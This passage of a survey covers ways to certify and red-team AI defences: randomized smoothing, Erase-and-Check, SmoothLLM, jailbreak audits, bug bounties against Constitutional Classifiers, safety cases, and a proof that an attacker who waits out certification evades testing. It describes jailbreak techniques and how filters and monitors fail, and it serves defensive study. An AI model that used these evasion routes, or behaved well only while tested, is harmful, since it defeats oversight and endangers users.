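Image classifiers were the first large AI systems to get a guarantee like this. They can be very accurate on random test images and still fail when somebody alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, observed that stronger attacks had broken most defences that lacked a proof. They proved a tight guarantee for randomized smoothing, a method that two earlier papers had introduced.

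One way to classify an image x is to run any classifier f on many copies of x, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and return the most frequent class. An attacker who shifts x by a small amount δ barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the vote can't change much either.

To find how small δ has to be, consider two classes, A and B, and let p be the probability that f returns A on a noisy copy of x. Let r be the length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Since we know nothing about f except p, we have to assume the worst case, which is the classifier that returns A least often on noisy copies of x + δ, among all those that return A with probability p on noisy copies of x.

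That classifier returns B wherever the shift increases the probability density by the largest factor. These are the points farthest along the direction of δ. So the worst classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and returns A on the near side.

Only the part of the noise that points along δ now matters, and it has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. For A to have probability p around x, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the attacker's shift, the noisy copies are centred a distance r closer to it, and the probability of A falls to

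Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

Class A keeps its majority as long as this is above 1/2, which means that the expression in brackets must be positive. So no change shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. With more than two classes, the formula still holds if B stands for all the others together. Cohen and colleagues also proved that R can't be any larger without further knowledge of f, because for any longer change some classifier with the same p would give a different answer.

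### A binomial bound that survives an adaptive attacker

The true p is unknown, so the defender estimates it with the same statistics that certify a failure rate. Suppose that all n noisy copies of an image return class A. At an error level of α, the lower confidence bound on p is α^(1/n). With 1,000 copies and α = 0.001,

p ≥ 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.993, and R = σΦ⁻¹(0.993) ≈ 2.46σ.

If σ is 0.5, the radius is about 1.23. For scale, Cohen and colleagues note that a change of length 1 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

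More copies help less and less, even when the vote is unanimous:

| Unanimous noisy copies | Lower bound on p (α = 0.001) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

The independent trials in this calculation are the noisy copies. The attacker may know f completely and may have spent a year choosing the image. But the defender draws the noise only after the image arrives, so for that image the n results are independent and have the same p. The i.i.d. assumption, which fails when attackers supply the trials, holds here because the defender supplies them. (It would fail if the attacker could predict the noise, for example because the defender reused a random seed.)

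Each certificate still has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so an attacker who submits a million images could expect as many as 1,000 false ones. This is easy to fix by lowering the error level to one in a billion per image. The chance of even one false certificate in a million is then at most 0.1%, and 1,000 noisy copies that all get the same label still give a radius of 2.04σ.

A certificate for a single image therefore covers every attacker who changes it by less than R. But many images don't get a correct certificate. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their best classifier for a radius of 0.5 gave the right answer and certified it to at least that radius for 49% of the images. The figure fell to 37% for a radius of 1 and 12% for a radius of 3. These percentages are averages over a test distribution, and an attacker who can choose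 the starting image will choose one without a correct certificate.

### From pixels to prompts

Text has no obvious equivalent of a change too small to see. An attacker can add whatever text makes a chatbot comply with a harmful request, however odd it looks. A proof therefore has to specify which additions or changes it covers. The first certificates for chatbots focused on adversarial suffixes, strings of apparent gibberish that an automated search appends to a request. The best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients.

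*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes Erase-and-Check. This procedure removes the last token (a word or piece of a word) of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens, and runs a safety filter on the original and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the procedure rejects the prompt.

The proof takes one line. If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the request itself, so a filter that recognises the bare request will also catch the attack. How the attacker found the suffix makes no difference. For harmful requests from any distribution,

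P(the procedure flags request + suffix) ≥ P(the filter flags the request alone).

Testers can measure the right-hand side without running any attacks. On AdvBench, a filter based on the language model Llama 2 caught 92% of the bare requests, and a smaller, specially trained classifier caught all of them. If testers draw 299 harmful requests from a named distribution and the filter catches every one, the usual 1% bound on its misses also holds for requests from that distribution with any suffix of up to d tokens added. This is a rare case in which a certified rate for ordinary inputs carries over to inputs that an attacker has partly written. It holds only if the attacker controls just the suffix, because an attacker who can also choose the request will pick one that the filter misses.

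The number of filter runs grows quickly as the guarantee covers more kinds of addition. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the filter runs 21 times. If the attacker can insert a block of that length anywhere in a 100-token prompt, it runs about 2,000 times. If the attacker can scatter three separate tokens through the prompt, it runs almost 170,000 times. Each extra run is also another chance to reject a harmless prompt. With Llama 2 and suffixes of up to 20 tokens, Kumar and colleagues found that the procedure still classified 97% of safe prompts correctly.

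### SmoothLLM and the fragile suffix

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted randomized smoothing to prompts. The defence makes N copies of a prompt, changes a random share of the characters in each, and gets a reply to every copy. A judge decides which replies are harmful, and the defence returns a reply that agrees with the majority. The idea came from an experiment where changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could cut its success rate to below 1%.

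The certificate turns this fragility into an assumption. A suffix is k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and works otherwise. Let s be the probability that a randomly altered copy no longer produces a harmful reply. Then the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, j) × s^j × (1 − s)^(N − j), summed from j = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the proof as N flips of a biased coin. In a 240-character prompt that ends in a 100-character suffix, changing 10% of the characters alters 24. If k is 6, s is about 97.8%, and with 10 copies the attack succeeds about twice in 100 million attempts.

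Robey and colleagues call the assumption a simplifying one. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that it rarely holds. The attack success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, but it did not drop to zero. They therefore relaxed the condition, calling a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if the attack still works with probability at most ε once at least k of the suffix's characters have changed.

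In their worked example, GCG suffixes against Llama 2 had a success rate of approximately

0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

after k changed characters. They had first set ε to 0.05, as a residual success rate that an organisation might accept, and the curve falls below that level at k = 6. For the same 240-character prompt, s is now at least 0.95 × 97.8%, or about 93%, and the attack gets through 10 copies about twice in 100,000 attempts.

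That figure is probably far too optimistic against a real attacker. The fitted curve is an average over many suffixes, but the formula applies it to each one. Suppose one suffix in 20 survives every alteration and the rest always fail after six changes. The average is still 5%, but the vote never stops the suffixes that survive, so 5% of attacks succeed, not two in 100,000. Attackers can also keep using the suffixes that work.

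Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge other limits. They assume the attacker can't see the random changes or adapt to them within a single call, and the curve needs refitting for every combination of model and attack. They also tested PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording a request until the target complies. Its prompts survived character changes much better than GCG's, because their effect depends more on meaning than on exact spelling.

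Cohen and colleagues limit how far the attacker can move the input, and Kumar and colleagues limit how much text the attacker can add. SmoothLLM's proof instead assumes that the attacker's text is fragile, and an attacker who knows about the defence has good reason to look for text that isn't. Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM resisted versions of GCG adapted to it, but that result covers only those attacks and isn't part of the proof.

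### An audit with attacks that have no suffix

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested these defences against attacks written in fluent, ordinary language. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from more than 40 public sources. The prompts used role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings. They contain no suffix to erase, and swapping a few letters leaves their meaning intact.

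The researchers ran six defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, which produced 13,800 records. Another model judged the replies, and three people checked a subset of its verdicts. Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down predictions of how each defence would behave if its assumption failed. In that case, SmoothLLM's vote would follow the undefended model, and Erase-and-Check would perform equally well at every depth of erasure.

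These are the shares of the 100 prompts that succeeded against each model:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% |

Both predictions came true. SmoothLLM's mean corresponds to 11 more successes in 600 attempts than with no defence, a difference that chance could easily explain. Erase-and-Check had the same mean whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

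Pratap and colleagues also argue that a defence can do harm, and cite the rise from 24% to 38% for Phi-4 under SmoothLLM. Their test gives a p-value of about 0.03. But the audit contains 30 such comparisons between a defence and no defence, with no correction for their number, and one or two results that strong would be likely by chance alone. Erase-and-Check, as originally designed, can only block prompts, so it shouldn't make a model comply more often, yet successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0 to 11 when it was used. Either the replies varied a lot between runs or the audit's implementation differs from the original.

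The other four defences had no proof that covered jailbreaks. Two of them, which reword or reconstruct the prompt and then take a vote, had mean success rates of 16.0% and 10.7%. A filter for statistically unusual text found none in 3,000 records. The last monitored conversations in which the attacker spread a request over four turns, and it raised no alarm in 2,220 of the 2,526 that ended in a jailbreak.

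The audit's prompts fall outside the conditions of the proofs, so the results don't refute any theorem, but they show how easily an attacker can violate those conditions. The prompts came from public collections and nobody had tailored them to the defences, so a determined attacker would presumably do better.

### How much the proofs cover

Those who certify a named distribution make a similar objection to the whole approach, that "every attacker" means only every attacker who makes one kind of change. A stronger theorem would help only up to a point. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit from the number of keywords in a prompt. If changing K words can reverse the correct verdict on a prompt, no sound certificate can cover K changed words. For instance, replacing "hack" with "log" makes a request for help to hack into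 a network harmless, so no sound certificate for that request can cover even one changed word. For the short requests in AdvBench, the limit averages 2.12 changed tokens.

Their defence, DiffTextPure, comes close to that limit. It randomly masks or replaces tokens, uses a language model to restore readable text, and passes the result to a safety detector. The best version is certified for an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. For suffixes, the average is 6.41 tokens with random replacement and 6.57 with masking.

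The masking version shows why these numbers are so small. Suppose that the noise masks each token with probability β and that the attacker changes d tokens. With probability β^d the noise hides all the changes, and the detector then sees the same text as it would without the attack. In the worst case, it misses the attack in every other copy. If the detector flags a share p of the noisy copies of the original request, it still flags at least

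p − (1 − β^d)

of them after the attack. With β = 0.25 and d = 6, β^d is about 0.024%, so the bound is useful only if p is above 99.976%. By the formula for unanimous votes, confirming such a p at an error level of 0.001 takes about 28,000 noisy copies of a single prompt.

Within its limits, though, a proof still holds when somebody invents a better way to search for attacks. Erase-and-Check's guarantee for suffixes of up to 20 tokens covers search algorithms that don't exist yet, unlike a certificate for a named set of attacks.

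When there is no proof, security researchers test a defence by attacking it as hard as they can. Cohen and colleagues point out that a failed attack shows only that this particular attack found no weakness. Chen and colleagues improved an existing suffix attack, gave it full access to the models, and ran it against four published defences. On AdvBench, the defences resisted between 0% and 2% of the attacks, although they had performed reasonably well against attackers without such access.

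DiffTextPure resisted 80% to 88% of the same attacks, which used suffixes of 20 tokens. Its proof covers suffixes of between six and seven tokens on average. For longer suffixes, the only evidence is that one strong attack usually failed, and Chen and colleagues warn that a better attack could lower the figure.

When an attack fails, repeating it independently can still bound the success rate of that one procedure, just as a certificate bounds the failure rate on a named distribution. Testers can also report how much time, money and skill the attack used before it failed. People who measure security by the attacker's effort start from these figures.

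## The case for measuring attacker effort

A bank vault only needs to resist burglars for longer than the police take to arrive. Similarly, a system that somebody will eventually break may be secure enough if breaking it takes more work than most attackers can put in.

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed measuring security by the effort an attacker spends before a breach (any event that violates the system's security requirements). They started from reliability theory, which describes a system by how long it runs before it fails. Time is a poor measure of resistance to attack, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Effort would combine the attacker's money, hours, experience and ability. It includes work done away from the target, such as studying a similar system. It also doesn't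 have to build up over time, since a large bribe is more likely to work than a small one as soon as somebody offers it.

They also argued that security never has a fixed operational profile. Attackers invent inputs nobody had imagined, so the probability of those inputs rises from zero, and they abandon approaches that no longer look promising. There is therefore no single failure rate to certify, but the effort needed for a breach can still have a distribution if someone specifies the kind of attackers and the conditions.

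Measuring effort also separates a system's resistance from the number of people attacking it. To estimate the probability of a breach this year, an owner needs to know how breaches depend on effort and how much effort attackers will spend. Littlewood and colleagues dealt only with the first. A jump in the share of hostile inputs makes a breach happen sooner, but it need not change how much effort the breach takes.

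### The security function and the hazard rate

Let E be the effort an attacker spends before the next breach. The security function is

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system withstands an effort of e. If R(100 hours) is 0.9, it has a 90% chance of surviving 100 hours of attack. With f(e) for the probability density of E, the hazard rate is

h(e) = f(e) / R(e).

The hazard rate h is the rate of breaches at effort e, given that none has happened so far. If h is 0.002 per hour after 100 hours, an attacker who has failed for that long has about a 0.2% chance of succeeding in the next hour.

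In the simplest model the hazard is a constant λ, so R(e) = exp(−λe). Failed attempts then don't change the next attempt's chance of success. Littlewood and colleagues considered this plausible for accidental software failures but were unsure about attacks, because attackers choose what to try next.

A sensible attacker tries the most promising ideas first, which makes the hazard fall. Suppose she has three ideas, each of which takes ten hours, with success probabilities of 30%, 10% and 2%. The system's chance of surviving is 70% after the first idea, 63% after the second and just under 62% after the third. If she has no more ideas, R(e) stays there however much longer she works. Littlewood and colleagues allow for the possibility that even unlimited effort might not produce a breach.

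The hazard rises as an attacker learns. Their example is an attacker who guesses passwords from a finite list and never repeats a guess. With 1,000 equally likely passwords, her first guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. After 900 failures, her next guess has a 1% chance. She could also sell her list of wrong guesses to another attacker, who would then need less effort.

The two tendencies might roughly cancel, leaving a nearly constant hazard. Assuming a constant hazard is most reasonable when an owner faces a long series of brief attacks by different people. Littlewood and colleagues left the question for experiments to settle.

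### Why total effort is not enough

If n attackers spend efforts e₁ to eₙ, and all have the same constant hazard and act independently, the probability of no breach is

exp(−λ(e₁ + … + eₙ)).

In this model, only total effort matters, so 1,000 people who try for an hour each are as dangerous as one person who tries for 1,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues called the model very naïve. They suspected that different attackers choose from much the same small set of ideas, and they asked how a given total effort would have to be divided among attackers to pose the greatest threat to a system's owner.

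The password example gives a partial answer. Suppose ten attackers make 100 guesses each. The total effort is always 1,000 guesses, but the chance of a breach depends on how they choose them. If they all try the same 100 passwords, the chance is 10%. If each picks 100 at random, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they divide the list between them, they are certain to succeed.

### What 3,000 hours without a breach would bound

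Suppose that a red team, a group recruited to attack a system so that its developer can learn from the results, works for 3,000 hours without a breach. With a constant hazard, the largest value of λ that 95% confidence allows satisfies

exp(−3,000λ) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.001 per hour.

This is the rule of three with hours in place of trials, and it gives an upper bound of about one breach per 1,000 hours.

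The bound is weak for a public service even if every assumption holds. If λ equals 0.001, the chance of surviving 10,000 hours of public attacks is exp(−10), or less than 0.005%. To show with 95% confidence that a system has a 95% chance of surviving those 10,000 hours, the red team would need to attack it for about 584,000 hours without a breach, which is almost 300 years of full-time work for one person.

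Differences in skill make the average misleading. Suppose a red team consists of 150 people who work for 20 hours each. They come from a population in which one person in 1,000 finds breaches at a rate of one per 20 hours and everyone else can't find any. The team has an 86% chance of containing no such expert and therefore finding nothing. The bound is still correct for the population, whose average starting rate is one breach per 20,000 hours. But a criminal group that hires an expert will need only 20 hours on average to find a breach.

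Learning can make the extrapolation wrong even when everyone has the same ability. Suppose nobody can succeed in the first 100 hours, because it takes that long to understand the system, and the hazard afterwards is one breach per 100 hours. The same red team is certain to find nothing. An attacker who spends 400 hours has a 95% chance of success, whereas the bound of one breach per 1,000 hours implies at most 33%.

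Fewer people working for longer would have revealed that danger, but their later hours may add little evidence if they run out of ideas. If five people spend 600 hours each and have nothing new to try after the first 50, the team has done about 250 hours of useful work. The bound for fresh attackers with similar ideas is then closer to one breach per 83 hours.

Public attackers can also build on each other's work, which a red team may have no chance to do. Once someone publishes a working method, the next person may need only minutes to succeed. Littlewood and colleagues noted that many breaches can follow the first with little effort, so they defined E as the effort up to the first breach through a particular vulnerability.

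### Thirteen attackers and a Unix network

Two of the model's creators then helped test whether anyone could collect the data it needs. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reports a pilot experiment at Chalmers University in Gothenburg, in which final-year computer engineering students were allowed to attack a working network of 22 Unix workstations and a shared file server. The students were ordinary users of the network, with physical access to the workstations but not the server. They could not work together, and they had to record their time, methods and gains.

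Twenty-two people came to the briefing and 13 took part. In seven weeks they submitted 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. Nine tried the most common attack, which required physical access to a workstation, and all nine succeeded. Seven went on to take control of the whole system. About two-thirds of the attack methods were standard ones that the students seemed to know already.

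The network's administrator hardly noticed the attackers. His only definite response to one was to change back a password, though he also shut the system down a few times because of excessive load. An owner who estimated the effort needed for a breach from his own observations would have missed most of the breaches.

Effort proved very hard to measure. Some students counted planning time, while others counted only time at the keyboard. Some worked on several attacks at once and couldn't divide their hours between them. Others left programs running on many machines, or set traps that depended on what another user did. Many used free software, so an hour of their time drew on much more work by the people who wrote it. Olovsson and colleagues found no way to combine these quantities into a single number.

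The participants didn't agree on what a breach was either, and some recorded only their most impressive successes. Many lost interest after taking control of the server, and very few tried further methods after one or two breaches. Real attackers may well behave the same way, but this behaviour left little data on how hard the next breach would have been. Olovsson and colleagues concluded that experiments of this kind were feasible, but that their own data were too sparse for the detailed modelling. *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, 1994) also presents the pilot as a test of feasibility.

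The doctoral thesis *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996) draws on two such experiments. It divides the attacking process into three phases, with most of the attacks in the "standard attack phase". Statistical tests found it "not improbable" that an exponential distribution describes the attackers' behaviour within that phase. This modestly supports a constant hazard, since a small sample can be compatible with many distributions. It also provides little evidence about a persistent attacker who has moved on to another phase.

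Later research did not fill the gap. Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis*, reviewed work published between 1981 and 2008 and found that the validity of most methods was still unclear. Few researchers had compared their models with data from systems in use, and many had borrowed assumptions from other fields without evidence that they held for security.

### Bug bounties for chatbots

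AI developers now collect effort data on a much larger scale through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports one such bounty, which tested a safeguard that Anthropic had built for its Claude models. The safeguard uses additional models to screen inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field.

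Anthropic invited 405 people and estimates that 183 were active. Their task was to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and a successful report could earn up to $15,000. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort from usage logs and participants' self-reported hours. Their estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and they warn that self-reporting may have inflated it. For 4,720 hours of effort, the constant-hazard model gives an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. For 3,242 hours, the bound is about one per 1,100.

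The bound applies only to universal jailbreaks. If one harmful answer counts as a breach, the participants found dozens. More than 30 reports included a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest question, and four included one to the hardest.

The count also depends on how the system is defined. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a deployment error that let through some text the classifier had flagged. Sharma and colleagues excluded the report because the classifier had worked. Littlewood and colleagues would probably have included it, since they define the system broadly enough to include bribery of staff. If the report is counted, there was one breach in 4,720 hours, and the upper bound is about one per 1,000 hours.

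Active participants spent about 26 hours on average, so the result is weak evidence of what someone could do in six months. Participants also earned money once the answers they obtained reached half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, which gave them little reason to look for stronger attacks. The tested prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published bounty results for four more practical versions. They count as high-risk any attack that answers more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

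| Version | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk attacks found | Attacks per 100,000 queries | 95% upper bound per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

The upper bounds come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which treats each query as an independent trial. This assumption is generous, since one person's queries are usually variations on a few ideas. The production version has the lowest observed rate, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust of the four. But the two-stage version has the lowest upper bound, because it withstood almost three times as many queries. The production version's improvement over the last generation is plausible, but the counts don't establish it, because a count as low as one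 would occur about 15% of the time even if the production version were no better.

The last-generation version also shows that a clean record is weak evidence about a related system. It used the same basic design as the prototype that had survived 4,720 hours, but it refused less than 0.1% of production traffic. Four of the 13 high-risk attacks found against it got answers to every target question, and the people who found those four reported working an average of 27 hours.

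The single high-risk attack on the production version took 30 hours to find. Some people can therefore succeed that quickly, but 30 hours isn't an estimate of how long a typical attacker needs. If everybody gives up after 60 hours and the hazard is low and constant, those who succeed will take about 30 hours on average, whatever the hazard is. An average over successes alone may therefore depend more on how long people keep trying than on how strong the system is. A better estimate also counts the hours of those who failed. Total effort on the production version was about 1,736 hours, for which the constant-hazard model gives an upper bound on the rate of one high-risk attack per 366 hours.

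The clearest evidence about attacker skill is in a footnote to the two-stage results. In 569,000 queries, no bounty participant found an attack that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore implies a limit of one such discovery per 190,000 queries only for people like its participants, using similar methods.

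### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

How many hours are enough depends on what attackers would do with a working jailbreak and how long they would keep trying. Sharma and colleagues give a simplified calculation for a harmful project with several steps. Based on their most successful participant, they assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the project has ten steps and each needs a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. That figure assumes the steps are independent. If one jailbreak works either on every step or on none, the chance is 60%.

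*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) gives a fuller method. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's hypothetical example, specialists write a representative set of harmful requests, and each red-teamer tries to get them answered. A curve for each red-teamer shows how many requests they had got answered after a given amount of time. A separate test estimates how much time account bans would add.

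The next step is to calculate the expected damage in a year:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here, a is the expected number of serious attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the probability that an attempt lasting t succeeds, and f(t) is the probability density of the time attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce the risk by delaying the attacker. If an attacker needs 30 days to make a given number of requests to an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards adds 70 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success after 100 days rather than 30.

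Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success if the attacker completes all the requests and no chance otherwise. If 30% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 100, safeguards that lengthen the time needed to complete the requests from 30 days to 100 reduce the expected number of successes from 0.6 to 0.1 a year. Clymer and colleagues then subtract the risk that would exist without any AI assistant. If that is 0.05 successes a year, the assistant with safeguards adds the remaining 0.05.

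Only the 70-day figure in this calculation comes from the red team. Most of the other numbers come from expert judgement, and the result is very sensitive to some of them. If 15% of attackers would persist for 100 days, the expected number of successes is 0.3. Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but consider it more useful than no model.

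The case covers only novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It requires red-teamers to be more competent on average than these novices and to have at least the same resources. This makes the skill problem more manageable, but the estimate doesn't bound the risk from experts or well-funded groups.

Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent, and they say that some of their assumptions are false. Correlation alone would not change the expected damage, because expected values add whether or not attempts are independent. But sharing jailbreaks raises the expected damage by reducing the time that later attackers need. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the 70 days of evasion may shrink to almost nothing, which would return the expected number of successes in the example to 0.6 a year.

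Clymer and colleagues use illustrative numbers to simulate what happens after a universal jailbreak appears. The risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level, because attackers still need time to complete a harmful project. A developer who can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month is therefore fast enough. The argument fails for harms that take only a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. It also requires the developer to learn of the jailbreak promptly, so in their plan the red team keeps working after release, searches the internet for new methods and buys jailbreaks on the black market.

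## The case for monitoring after certification

Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to keep working after release because somebody may find a new jailbreak at any time. A system also needs monitoring even if nobody invents a new attack, because an attacker may already know of a weakness and wait to exploit it until testing ends.

Some cars have had software that kept emissions low during official tests but not on the road. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses this as an analogy and calculates how much harm a patient attacker can do. Its central result is a short proof that applies to any test, however strict, if inspection ends at certification.

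### A test that doesn't need independent trials

Testers can keep the error guarantee without assuming independence by using a sequential test, which updates a running score and ends as soon as the score is high enough.

In Singh's version, the tester picks an acceptable reference rate p₀ and a higher failure rate q that the certificate should rule out. The score starts at 1. The tester multiplies it by (1 − p₀)/(1 − q), which is more than 1, after each trial without a failure, and by p₀/q, which is less than 1, after each failure. The tester issues the certificate when the score reaches 1/β, where β is the largest acceptable chance of certifying a system that fails at rate q or more.

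With p₀ = 0.01%, q = 0.1% and β = 5%, the score has to reach 20, which takes 3,327 trials without a failure. That is slightly more than the fixed test's 2,995, but a single failure adds about 2,557 trials to this test instead of ending it.

To see why the error stays below β, let r be the probability that the next trial fails, given everything that has happened so far. The expected value of the next factor is

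r × p₀/q + (1 − r) × (1 − p₀)/(1 − q).

If r equals q, this is exactly 1, and it gets smaller as r rises. So for a system that always fails with probability q or more, the score never rises on average, whatever has already happened. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and can only make bets that are fair or worse. The gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20. This limit follows from Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes as central to sequential tests of this kind. Because the inequality limits the chance that the score ever reaches the line, the tester can check after every trial and stop at any point, which is why statisticians call the test anytime-valid.

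This argument doesn't require independent trials. Earlier outcomes can affect later ones, and an adaptive attacker can choose the inputs. But the failure probability must be at least q after every possible history, not just on average. Suppose a hidden random draw before the test decides whether the system fails on every trial (with probability 0.1%) or on none (99.9%). Each trial then has a 0.1% chance of failure, yet the system is certified 99.9% of the time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which certifies AI agents with a similar test, gives the same warning about perfectly dependent outcomes.

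### An attacker who waits for the certificate

The guarantee covers systems whose failure rate is high throughout the test, so an attacker can avoid detection by doing nothing until the test is over.

Singh assumes that the attacker can interfere with the system, can see when the tester issues the certificate, and still has access afterwards. While the attacker does nothing, the tester's observations have the same joint distribution as they would with no attacker. Singh also assumes that nobody can withdraw the certificate and that nobody inspects the system again.

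Let n be the total number of trials before and after certification, and let S₀ be the trial at which an unattacked system gets its certificate (infinite if it never does). Write (n − S₀)₊ for the number of trials left after that, which is zero if none are left. Let v be the probability that a trial fails while the attacker interferes. The expected number of failures after certification is then

v × E[(n − S₀)₊],

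where E stands for the expected value over all the randomness in the system and the test.

The proof compares two copies of the system, one with no attacker and one with an attacker who waits for the certificate before interfering. Both copies get the same random outcomes, and the tester makes the same random choices for each. The copies behave identically until certification, so both receive the certificate at trial S₀. After that, each remaining trial in the copy with the attacker fails with probability v. Multiplying v by the expected number of remaining trials gives the formula. This pairing, called a coupling, works for any test, including one that adapts to the results or makes secret random choices.

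Singh proves that no other attacker can do better against the sequential test above, provided that one intervention has no effect on later trials and the attacker can intervene as often as desired. Intervening before certification only delays or prevents the certificate. Other attackers might do better against some other tests.

The system that fails on one ordinary request in 100,000 has a 97% chance of passing 2,995 trials. Suppose the certificate permits 10,000 further requests without inspection, and the attacker can make half of them fail. Including the chance of passing, the expected number of failures is about 0.97 × 10,000 × 0.5 = 4,850, whereas a failure rate of 0.1% would produce ten. The certificate is still true of the test distribution, but the transfer bound can't extend it to inputs that could never have appeared in the test.

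A stricter test would not reduce the damage. Suppose that the certificate permits H uninspected demands, that an unattacked system fails at rate p_clean, and that it passes the test with probability at least 1 − γ. The expected number of extra failures is then at least

H × (v − p_clean) × (1 − γ).

This expression does not include the number of trials or the error level. In one of Singh's examples, ruling out a failure rate one percentage point above a reference of 45% takes about 22,942 trials on average, and the attacker can still start after those trials end. Issuing the certificate later helps only if it shortens the period without inspection.

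The requirement of perfect imitation is hard for a fault hidden inside the system to meet, because even a slight change to the output during the test gives the tester something to find. But an outsider who hasn't sent any inputs yet meets the requirement without trying, and most attackers on a public chatbot are in that position on the day of release.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* requires that a certificate stay in force once issued, and its implementation kept one in force through 340 consecutive failures. This is statistically sound because later failures can't change the fact that the score once reached the threshold, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether to keep the system running.

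### Simulated robots and banking agents

Singh tested a waiting attacker in simulated work by two robots controlled by language models. A trial counted as a failure if the commands brought the robots closer than a fixed limit, whether or not they touched. After certification, 34 of 36 scored trials were failures, compared with the nine in 40 Singh had measured earlier with no attacker.

The certificate in this experiment ruled out only failure rates of 88% or more, so three trials without a failure were enough to get it. Even a system that failed half the time would eventually have passed. Singh describes 88% as a diagnostic setting, not a safety standard. In a second robot task, an attacker that waited until after certification produced 14 failures in 31 trials, about the same share as the 18 in 40 without an attacker. So the robot tests show in simulation that an attacker can succeed by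 waiting, but the case against stricter certificates rests on the proof.

The banking experiment had a better design. Singh used AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools. Singh first assessed an agent without interference, which ruled out a failure rate of 30%. Singh then continued each assessment in two ways with the same four tasks, and randomly chose which continuation the attacker could interfere with. An unauthorised transfer or password change counted as a violation.

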